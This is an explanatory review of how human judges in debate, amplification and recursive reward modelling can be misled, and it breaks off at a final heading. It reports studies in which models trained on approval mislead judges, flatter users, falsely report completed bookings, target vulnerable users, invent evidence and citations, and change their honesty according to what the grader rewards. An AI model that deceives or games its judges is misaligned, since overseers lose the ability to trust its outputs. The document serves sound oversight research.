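# Human judges as a point of attack in debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

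## What do debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling ask of a human judge?

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. Three proposals from 2018 still shape it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, and a model learns to imitate the whole process. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants that people have trained on simpler work help them score the next, harder task. The machinery differs a good deal, but under each proposal the behaviour of the finished system goes back to verdicts, scores or answers that people gave. The person who gives them is the judge. (A judge who labels training data is usually called an annotator.)

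Some inputs mislead human judges far more reliably than others. Training that rewards whatever the judge approves of can produce such inputs without anyone looking for them. A scheme's vulnerability depends on what the judge reads, when they read it, and how the verdict is used.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Much of modern AI training is reinforcement learning: a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. In a board game the reward can come from the score, but somebody has to judge whether a summary of a document is accurate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes how to turn such judgments into rewards. People look at samples of the system's behaviour and give feedback, for instance by saying which of two attempts is better. A second model, the reward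 model, learns to predict that feedback. It then scores the system's attempts in place of people, who keep giving new feedback. This saves labour because a system could need weeks of play to master one Atari game, and nobody can score every move.

This arrangement can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward model may mispredict people's verdicts. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores rose while the real game score collapsed. New verdicts can correct this fault, because a person who sees the exploit will mark it down. Second, the reward model may correctly predict verdicts that are themselves wrong, in which case new verdicts from the same people will repeat the mistake. Comparing the reward model's scores with human scores on the same material detects the first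 fault but not the second.

Human mistakes matter more as the work gets harder to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, and can judge some others without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unless somebody points it out, and the supposed flaw may itself rest on a mistake that somebody else has to point out.

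As systems improve, more of their work moves up this ladder. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that this happens because people give better systems more important tasks, which take more reasoning to assess, and because these systems can produce plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are not obvious. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, add that AI agents make mistakes unlike a human colleague's, which reviewers may struggle to spot. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Judges in earlier experiments also had an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In a reanalysis of work that had seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, *Confirmation bias* (2026) found that the judges' knowledge of things the models did not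 know had probably helped.

One invented example can illustrate all three schemes. A team concludes in a 40-page technical report that a new coating halves corrosion in steel pipes, and the question is whether the conclusion follows from their data. It doesn't, because they measured the coated pipes after eight months and the uncoated ones after twelve, then converted both figures to yearly rates as if corrosion were steady. A graph elsewhere in the report shows that it speeds up after the eighth month. A reader with an hour and no knowledge of metallurgy could easily miss this. If that reader simply rates a model's answers, they may well score a fluent "yes" higher than a clumsy "no".

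### Debate: one verdict at the end

Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and both agents train to win. Neither is assigned to lie, and both may defend the same answer. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the answer directly.

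One debater says that the corrosion report's conclusion follows, and the other says that it does not. The critic points to the table on page 31 with its unequal exposure times. The defender replies that the report converts everything to yearly rates. The critic answers that the conversion assumes steady corrosion, and quotes the graph on page 19. If the defender has nothing left to say, the critic should win. The judge has then read a few sentences and two excerpts and made one decision. To make it, the judge must see why a steady rate matters, and must notice if the defender's next reply is beside the point. The excerpts also have to be genuine. When a document is too long to show, the debaters reveal parts of it, and Irving and colleagues say that debate only works if those parts cannot be lies.

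The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments. Two strong debaters will each pick their best line, so the single path they trace is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between strong players is evidence about an opening move in Go. Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H plays the judge. Answering a question q directly corresponds to computing H(q). Checking an answer x that a model has found corresponds to ∃x H(q, x): there is some x that the judge accepts. Adding an opponent gives

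∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning that there is an answer x which the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Under the theorem behind this, one can choose a suitable judge H for any such problem, but that choice isn't available when H is a person. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and treat whether human judges are adequate as a question for experiment. They also expect that people won't have time to judge every training debate, so a reward model would judge most of them.

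### Amplification: a decision at every sub-question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person, H, and a model, X, that is useless at first. H receives a question, thinks of a sub-question that would help, and reads X's answer to it. H then uses that answer to choose another sub-question, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the original question. The researchers record every choice, and a second model, the "human predictor", learns to make the same choices. The human predictor takes over from H in producing large numbers of question-and-answer pairs, and X trains on those pairs.

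X begins by copying the simple answers the person can give unaided. The person can then use X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of the person would give.

Nobody on this team has to read the whole corrosion report, because the scheme lets the person look at small parts of a long document as needed. The person might ask which measurements support the headline figure, then whether the two groups of pipes were treated alike. If the answer is that the exposure times differ, the person might ask how the analysis corrected for the difference. The person has to decide whether to believe each sub-answer and what to ask next, then make one more decision about the final answer. If the person never thinks to ask about exposure times, the flaw stays hidden.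 If the person accepts a wrong sub-answer, the human predictor learns to accept similar answers, and X trains on the result.

In this basic version, X learns by imitation and is not rewarded for persuading the person, which weakens the pressure towards misleading sub-answers. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would derive a reward from the person and model working together and train X to maximise it, which would bring the pressure back. Whether the small pieces protect the person is a separate question.

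### Recursive reward modelling: scoring the help, then the work

Leike and colleagues apply reward modelling repeatedly. People first train an assistant, A₁, on a narrow task that they can score unaided. A₁ then helps them score a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. An assistant may help by summarising long material, supplying background, or solving a sub-problem that the person has split off. In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a second agent reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and the paper reflects the results.

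For the corrosion report, A₂ might give a reasoned opinion on whether the conclusion follows, and A₁ might list differences in how the two groups of pipes were treated. The person scores A₁'s list for accuracy and usefulness, and that score trains A₁. The person then uses the list to judge whether A₂'s opinion is right, and that score trains A₂. A reward model learns from the scores at each level. As levels are added, the person does a smaller share of the checking and relies more on assistants, so each human score matters more. A judge who gave high scores to long, tidy lists that left out the exposure times would train A₁ to omit those times, and would then rely on A₁ to assess A₂.

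### Random, systematic and searched-for error

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describe the judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people are not perfectly consistent. Random error is the part of the judges' error that varies between judges or occasions, and pooling verdicts reduces it. If eleven judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 92% of the time.

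Systematic error is a mistake that most judges make on the same input. Suppose the corrosion report misleads most readers, and each of the eleven judges has only a 30% chance of being right. Their majority vote is then right about 8% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes of such errors.

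A judge's error rate also depends on which questions the judge sees, and training the debaters changes those questions. Hilton and Irving point out that if judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally meet, trained debaters will bring them a different set, most of which could fall within that 1%. The judges would then be wrong most of the time, even though the 1% figure would still be correct for the questions people normally meet.

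A little searching is enough to produce this effect. Suppose each of a model's attempts has a 1% chance of being a wrong answer that the judge finds more convincing than any right one. If the developers generate a hundred attempts and keep the one the same judge likes best, the chance that the judge is misled rises to 63%. With five hundred attempts, it passes 99%.

Irving and colleagues' one machine experiment shows the same thing on a small scale, with a program as judge. The program had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole digit then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a wrong one that it had to name in advance. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, so debate helped a great deal, but the remaining mistakes had a different pattern.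 Mistakes with random pixels were scattered across the digits, whereas the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which let players reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. The lying player chose each move by searching through thousands of simulated continuations, without any theory of the judge's weak spots.

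### Where crafted inputs come from

A crafted input is one that a person, a model or a training process wrote or selected for its effect on the judge's verdict. Christiano described the danger of such inputs in 2016, two years before the debate and amplification papers. He observed that human judgment behaves surprisingly badly on many inputs, whether because of trickery, threats or faults in the interface that collects the verdict, and that a system optimising hard for approval will tend to find them. A model that learns to imitate people acquires the same weaknesses. He preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how common bad inputs are, because the system is searching for them.

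Training alone can produce mistakes that human reviewers miss. When reviewers catch a mistake, the score falls and training removes the habit that led to it, but habits whose mistakes go unnoticed remain. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the mistakes left over are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument assumes that no model is trying to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell made the related point that a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They note that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but expect this to change as tasks get harder.

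The model being trained is a second possible source, if it learns to predict the judge and chooses its statements accordingly. Irving and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a system persuades a person to do something dangerous through text alone. They think one short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they favour short statements, which give the opposing debater time to expose the attempt.

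Crafted inputs can also come from someone outside the training process. The corrosion report may come from people who want their coating to sell and who put the exposure times in a footnote for that reason. An honest assistant that summarises the report faithfully could then pass their slant on to the judge. Such an outsider usually gets few attempts but knows something about readers, whereas a training run involves an enormous number of attempts and requires no such knowledge. A capable model inside a training run might have both the knowledge and the many attempts, which makes it the hardest of these sources to plan for.

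### The case for experiments on people

Irving and Askell argued that theory could not settle whether people judge well enough, and that the AI systems of 2019 were too weak at natural-language debate for a direct test. They proposed replacing the AI debaters with two people, one of them lying, and having a third person judge. The experimenters, but not the judge, would know the right answer. The wrong answer would have to be plausible, and the judge should not be able to spot the liar by tone of voice or hesitation.

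Such an experiment should measure how well the judge does against skilled opponents, but many people are reluctant or unpractised liars. An honest debater may therefore win only because the liar was poor. Irving and Askell worried mainly that a scheme would pass an experiment and later fail.

Irving and Askell's own informal trials, which they did not offer as data, show that a small misunderstanding can lead to a wrong verdict. In a debate about whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding and never corrected it. For the next debate the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study, among other questions, how well untrained people judge, whether anyone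 can identify or train better judges, and whether skill on one subject carries over to another.

Most of that programme has yet to be carried out. UK AISI draws its list of open problems from the 2019 paper. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgments enter at every stage of training and call the cognitive and social properties of those judgments "strikingly under-examined". The bottlenecks they name include biased and context-sensitive judgment, limited attention, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond the judge's expertise.

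### What each scheme assumes about its judge

According to Bowkis and colleagues, all three schemes assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each piece of the problem. They doubt this for research questions, where experts will still disagree about some pieces, such as how much weight an experiment deserves. Splitting the problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

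Debate rests on the claim that, before a given judge, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and Askell expected debate to correct the weaknesses of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify those of judges below it. They called this an intuition and said the threshold could vary widely between questions. One known obstacle is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A judge who has always trusted coatings may accept the yearly rates without scrutiny. Irving and colleagues offer one check that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still changing substantially at the end, the debate has not worked, though a settled opinion can also be wrong.

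Amplification requires a person who can coordinate several copies of the model so that together they do better than one, even if only slightly. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues could not test this, because a hand-written program took the person's place and made every decision without error. The experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Irving and colleagues restate the human requirement in terms close to those of debate, saying that lying must be harder than questioning a lie when the judge and the questioner are both human. The person must then be good at both finding the revealing question and assessing the reply.

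Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, and whether the report's conclusion follows is one. They propose also asking for an explanation, which they say is typically easier to assess than to write, but the judge is then rating a piece of persuasive prose. The scheme also needs the person to divide the evaluation without leaving gaps, since the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Finally, it needs mistakes to shrink as they pass from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues suggest that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for errors, might reduce them, but they leave open whether small mistakes in training an assistant grow into larger ones in the agents it helps to train.

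## Does training on human approval produce outputs that exploit the judge?

Training on human approval can produce outputs that exploit the judge, and in at least one widely used product it probably did. It is much less certain how often this happens when developers set up the training well. The best-known experiment with human judges had faults that pushed its models towards persuasion, and most of the other experiments used a language model or an automatic checker instead of a human judge.

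### What selection does by itself

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers to a hard question, and 10 of them are right. A good judge accepts all 10 right answers and only 3% of the 990 wrong ones, or about 30. If the developers then train the model on the approved answers, about three quarters of the training examples will be wrong answers that this judge could not tell from right ones.

The difficulty of the question does most of the damage. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were right, the same judge would approve 500 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so only 3% of the approved answers would be wrong. More generally, let α be the share of candidates that are right and ε the judge's false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. For a judge who accepts every right answer, the wrong share of the approved answers is

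(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε),

which approaches 1 as right answers become rare.

Generating more candidates does not help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) considers a system that generates answers until a checker accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is right settles at the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 25% in the example.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how often an automatic checker, used in place of a human judge, accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems of varying difficulty. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before the checker accepted a solution, and asked human experts to re-mark a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language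 models given the same task found far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the hardest group, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a similar rise on programming tasks. It explains that a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a false positive is more likely on the tasks that remain.

Scalable oversight is meant for hard tasks, where this arithmetic is least favourable. The arithmetic also assumes that the judge accepts a fixed 3% of wrong answers. Training would do further harm if it taught the model what makes this judge accept a wrong answer, because that rate would then rise. Testing for this requires human judges to assess wrong answers from the same model before and after training.

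### Human judges before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran that test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model against a reward that stands in for people's judgments.

Judges evaluated a model's work on two tasks. In the reading task, the model gets a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then picks an answer and argues for it. The judge, who also has the passage, gets three minutes to decide which answer is right. In the programming task, the model writes a program, and the judge has ten minutes to decide whether it is correct and may write and run tests. The 35 reading judges were native English speakers recruited through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The 10 programming judges were computer science or electronic engineering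 students with Python experience. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading models against one of two reward models. One had learned from earlier judges' verdicts on argued answers to this kind of question. The other was more general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because judges in the pilot wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple.

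| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training did little to improve the models' accuracy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points under the general reward model. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they did not rise merely because the model failed on different questions. In the first row, judges who had to choose between two answers were wrong more than half the time after training.

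Carelessness does not explain the judges' higher error rates. The reading judges used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three set-ups, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

Training made the wrong answers harder to detect. Before training, they often came with self-contradictory arguments or irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more plausible. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs passed those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed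 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easy to find.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the task and misled the judges far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. A method of reading a model's internal activity had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models trained on human approval.

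### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work and became suspicious of the code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports two serious faults in the reading task. The training software cut each story off after a few hundred words, and in 86–88% of cases the text that was left did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story.

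A model in that position can earn reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. The reward also rose, so in this version the model was earning approval by getting better at the task.

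Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups with the repair and did not repeat the part with human judges, so there is no false positive rate for the repaired model. In a further run, they put the truncation back but kept the newer model. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but something else, perhaps the older model or the prompt format, must have contributed to that pattern. The programming task had milder faults. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but nobody reran that training with the limits removed.

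Wen and colleagues replied that they had restricted the information on purpose, because real judges cannot check long sources in the time they have and many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The first reason has some force for scalable oversight, where the judge often sees only part of the material. But it justifies the blind reward model better than the blind model in training, since an AI system answering a question about the 40-page corrosion report would normally have the report. The published paper had also presented its training as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction.

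The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Attentive people working under a time limit approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained on a reward that could not reflect whether answers were correct. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary, well-built RLHF has this effect by default. It doesn't refute that claim either, because the repaired model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and those wrong answers may be more persuasive than before.

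### When the judge is the user

Unlike annotators, who usually follow instructions and judge answers to other people's questions, users rate answers to their own questions, often within seconds and before they can know whether the advice was good. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence about annotators but accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in a real product.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the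 main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because several changes were made at once, the ratings probably contributed, but they are not proven to be the only cause.

User approval also failed as a safety check. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had tried the model informally, said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the model. If people enjoy flattery, asking them whether they like a model will not reveal that training has made it flatter them.

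In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained chatbot on ratings from simulated users, played by language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was reporting bookings it had not made. In another scenario, users described a harmful habit and rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to encourage the habit.

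Not all users would reward that, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average rating or a random spot check could easily miss this. The vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise than they would be in practice, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment is weak evidence about real users, but it shows that a modest amount of training on flawed ratings can overcome a small model's safety training.

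Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, though in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

Asking for ratings later may help. *RLHS* (2025) argues that ratings given at the end of a conversation often misstate how useful the advice was. Its method has a model simulate what the user would do next and what would result, and evaluators see this before they rate the advice. In an online study with real users, the method improved measured usefulness and satisfaction. In the booking case, the user would find out about the missing ticket before giving a rating.

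### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Ratings do not have to be badly skewed for training to have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by

e^(β·r(y)),

where r(y) is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than corrections do.

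If a model initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, agreement rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. A model that initially never agreed would stay at zero, so firm knowledge of the subject gives some protection.

The extra point comes from people's comparisons. If the reward model fits those comparisons well, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction when the average log-odds of judges preferring agreement are positive. Near-unanimous verdicts weigh heavily in that average. Suppose judges prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs of answers, and 1% of the time in the tenth. They then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds slightly favour correction. A few falsehoods that almost every judge rejects can therefore outweigh a mild preference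 for agreement elsewhere.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question in a set where the user expresses such a belief, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others.

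This supports the claim that training amplifies a bias already present in the reward. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because the study collected no new human verdicts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone with a misconception may prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent annotator often won't have the same misconception. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of rater. Deliberately corrupted preference labels could also produce the same bias. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs that is just large enough to stop training from increasing that agreement. To apply it, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and training may produce outputs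 that exploit the detector, as it does with a judge.

Sycophancy may start before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had found it in models that had not yet had this training, although the result did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage.

### Invented support

A model can also win approval by making a claim look better supported than it is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both ratings and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more frequent.

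*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which persuasion was almost the whole reward. A language model, rather than a person, played a juror in cases from London's Central Criminal Court between 1674 and 1913. A second, smaller model played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

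The smaller of two prosecutor models faced a sceptical juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. It raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after training. Its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. By the end of training, it used false information in 73% of cases with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases with the sceptical one.

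Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, so the prosecutor did not have to invent evidence to do well. But the reward did not depend on whether the tactics were honest. Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate, because the prosecutor models got worse during training at recognising that a given invented claim was false, especially when asked in the middle of a case.

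Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Penalising each such tactic cut the number by more than half, though the models then improved much less at persuasion. The reduction may be somewhat overstated, because the same auditing model decided when to apply the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards.

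This is indirect evidence about human judges, because the jurors were a single model. Only experiments with people can show how well invented evidence works on them. The prosecutor also argued unopposed, an arrangement that debate researchers call consultancy and use as a comparison for debate. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that a claim was not on the list.

Fabricated citations are a more everyday case, because they look real until somebody looks them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the others had been trained further to be useful assistants. Asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated one from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. In the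 base models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, but these models seldom cited anything. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length does not explain the increase.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without information about whether the citations were real. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A judge who counts citations without checking them would reward the same feature.

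Naboulsi's verdict on whether such judges caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". The study never varied the reward during training, and a model that simply follows instructions might also invent sources when asked for them. Naboulsi also predicted in advance that further training would increase fabrication most on questions where real but obscure sources exist, and it did not. The timing is further evidence against the reward as the cause, because most of the increase appeared in the first stage of further training, when models imitate example answers and earn no reward for approval.

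### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

A model could have produced all the results so far by drifting towards whatever scored well, without representing the judge. A model that did represent its judge would be harder to supervise, because it could adjust as soon as it learned that the judge's standards had changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The judge in this study was the automated process that scores a model's work, so the results do not show how a model would treat a human judge.

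A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

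An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. A similar but weaker trend appeared across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Beliefs about the grader mattered more as training continued, while the balance between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

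The results come from one training run on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied across tests. They are still the most direct evidence that reward training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. The late version told to expect a reward for honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, so a developer who tested only that version would have had little reason to worry.

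## How easily can an annotator's recorded judgment be shifted?

The wording of the question, the layout of the page and the tone of an answer can each shift an annotator's label somewhat, and a recording error can reverse it, even when the annotator's standards have not changed. In an experiment that deliberately reversed annotators' choices, the annotators did not object to 91% of the reversals.

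### Swapping the choice afterwards

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option you chose for one you rejected. In the first experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces. When the experimenters swapped the chosen face for the other, people noticed only 13% of the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would object when their choices were swapped in the kind of task that supplies data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short conversations and, for each, picked the better of two AI answers shown side by side. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for reasons. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, with a heading that identified it as the one they had selected.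 Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

In 42 cases, people gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. In 71 cases, the reasons were too vague to match either answer. In the remaining 69, the reasons fitted the person's original choice, even though a different answer was on the screen.

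Some of those 69 may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine participants who had not objected to any of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that went unreported, and the share that went unnoticed is probably lower. As Wu points out, the difference doesn't matter to a platform that stores only the label, because an annotator who stays silent leaves the wrong label in place.

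This is a small study by a single author, and language models did most of the coding of the participants' reasons. The page made the swap hard to spot because it showed one answer without its label, whereas professional platforms often keep both answers on screen. Most importantly, the swap came after participants had compared the answers in the normal way and made their decision, so the study is weak evidence about how easily their evaluation could be shifted and better evidence that they would miss an error in the record.

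Developers therefore have to treat the interface as a trusted component, including all the software between the annotator's click and the training data. A software fault or a person with access to the database could reverse a verdict, and the annotator would be unlikely to notice. Wu mentions a case in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings produced by an AI model. Correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. In debate, a judge may spend a long time on an exchange that ends in one recorded choice, and reversing that choice rewards the wrong debater.

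### The same test on AI judges

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs of answers. After each model chose an answer and explained why, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The models could look up their first reply because it was still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and one of these went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 51.7%. Six still rejected it almost every time.

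Most of the models switched answers when the experimenter openly disagreed. The experimenter reported the model's choice correctly, but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time, although the experimenter offered no new argument. All fifteen models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. An AI judge does not tire, but these results suggest that developers should keep other people's opinions and unverified reports of its earlier verdicts out of its input.

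### The question and the page

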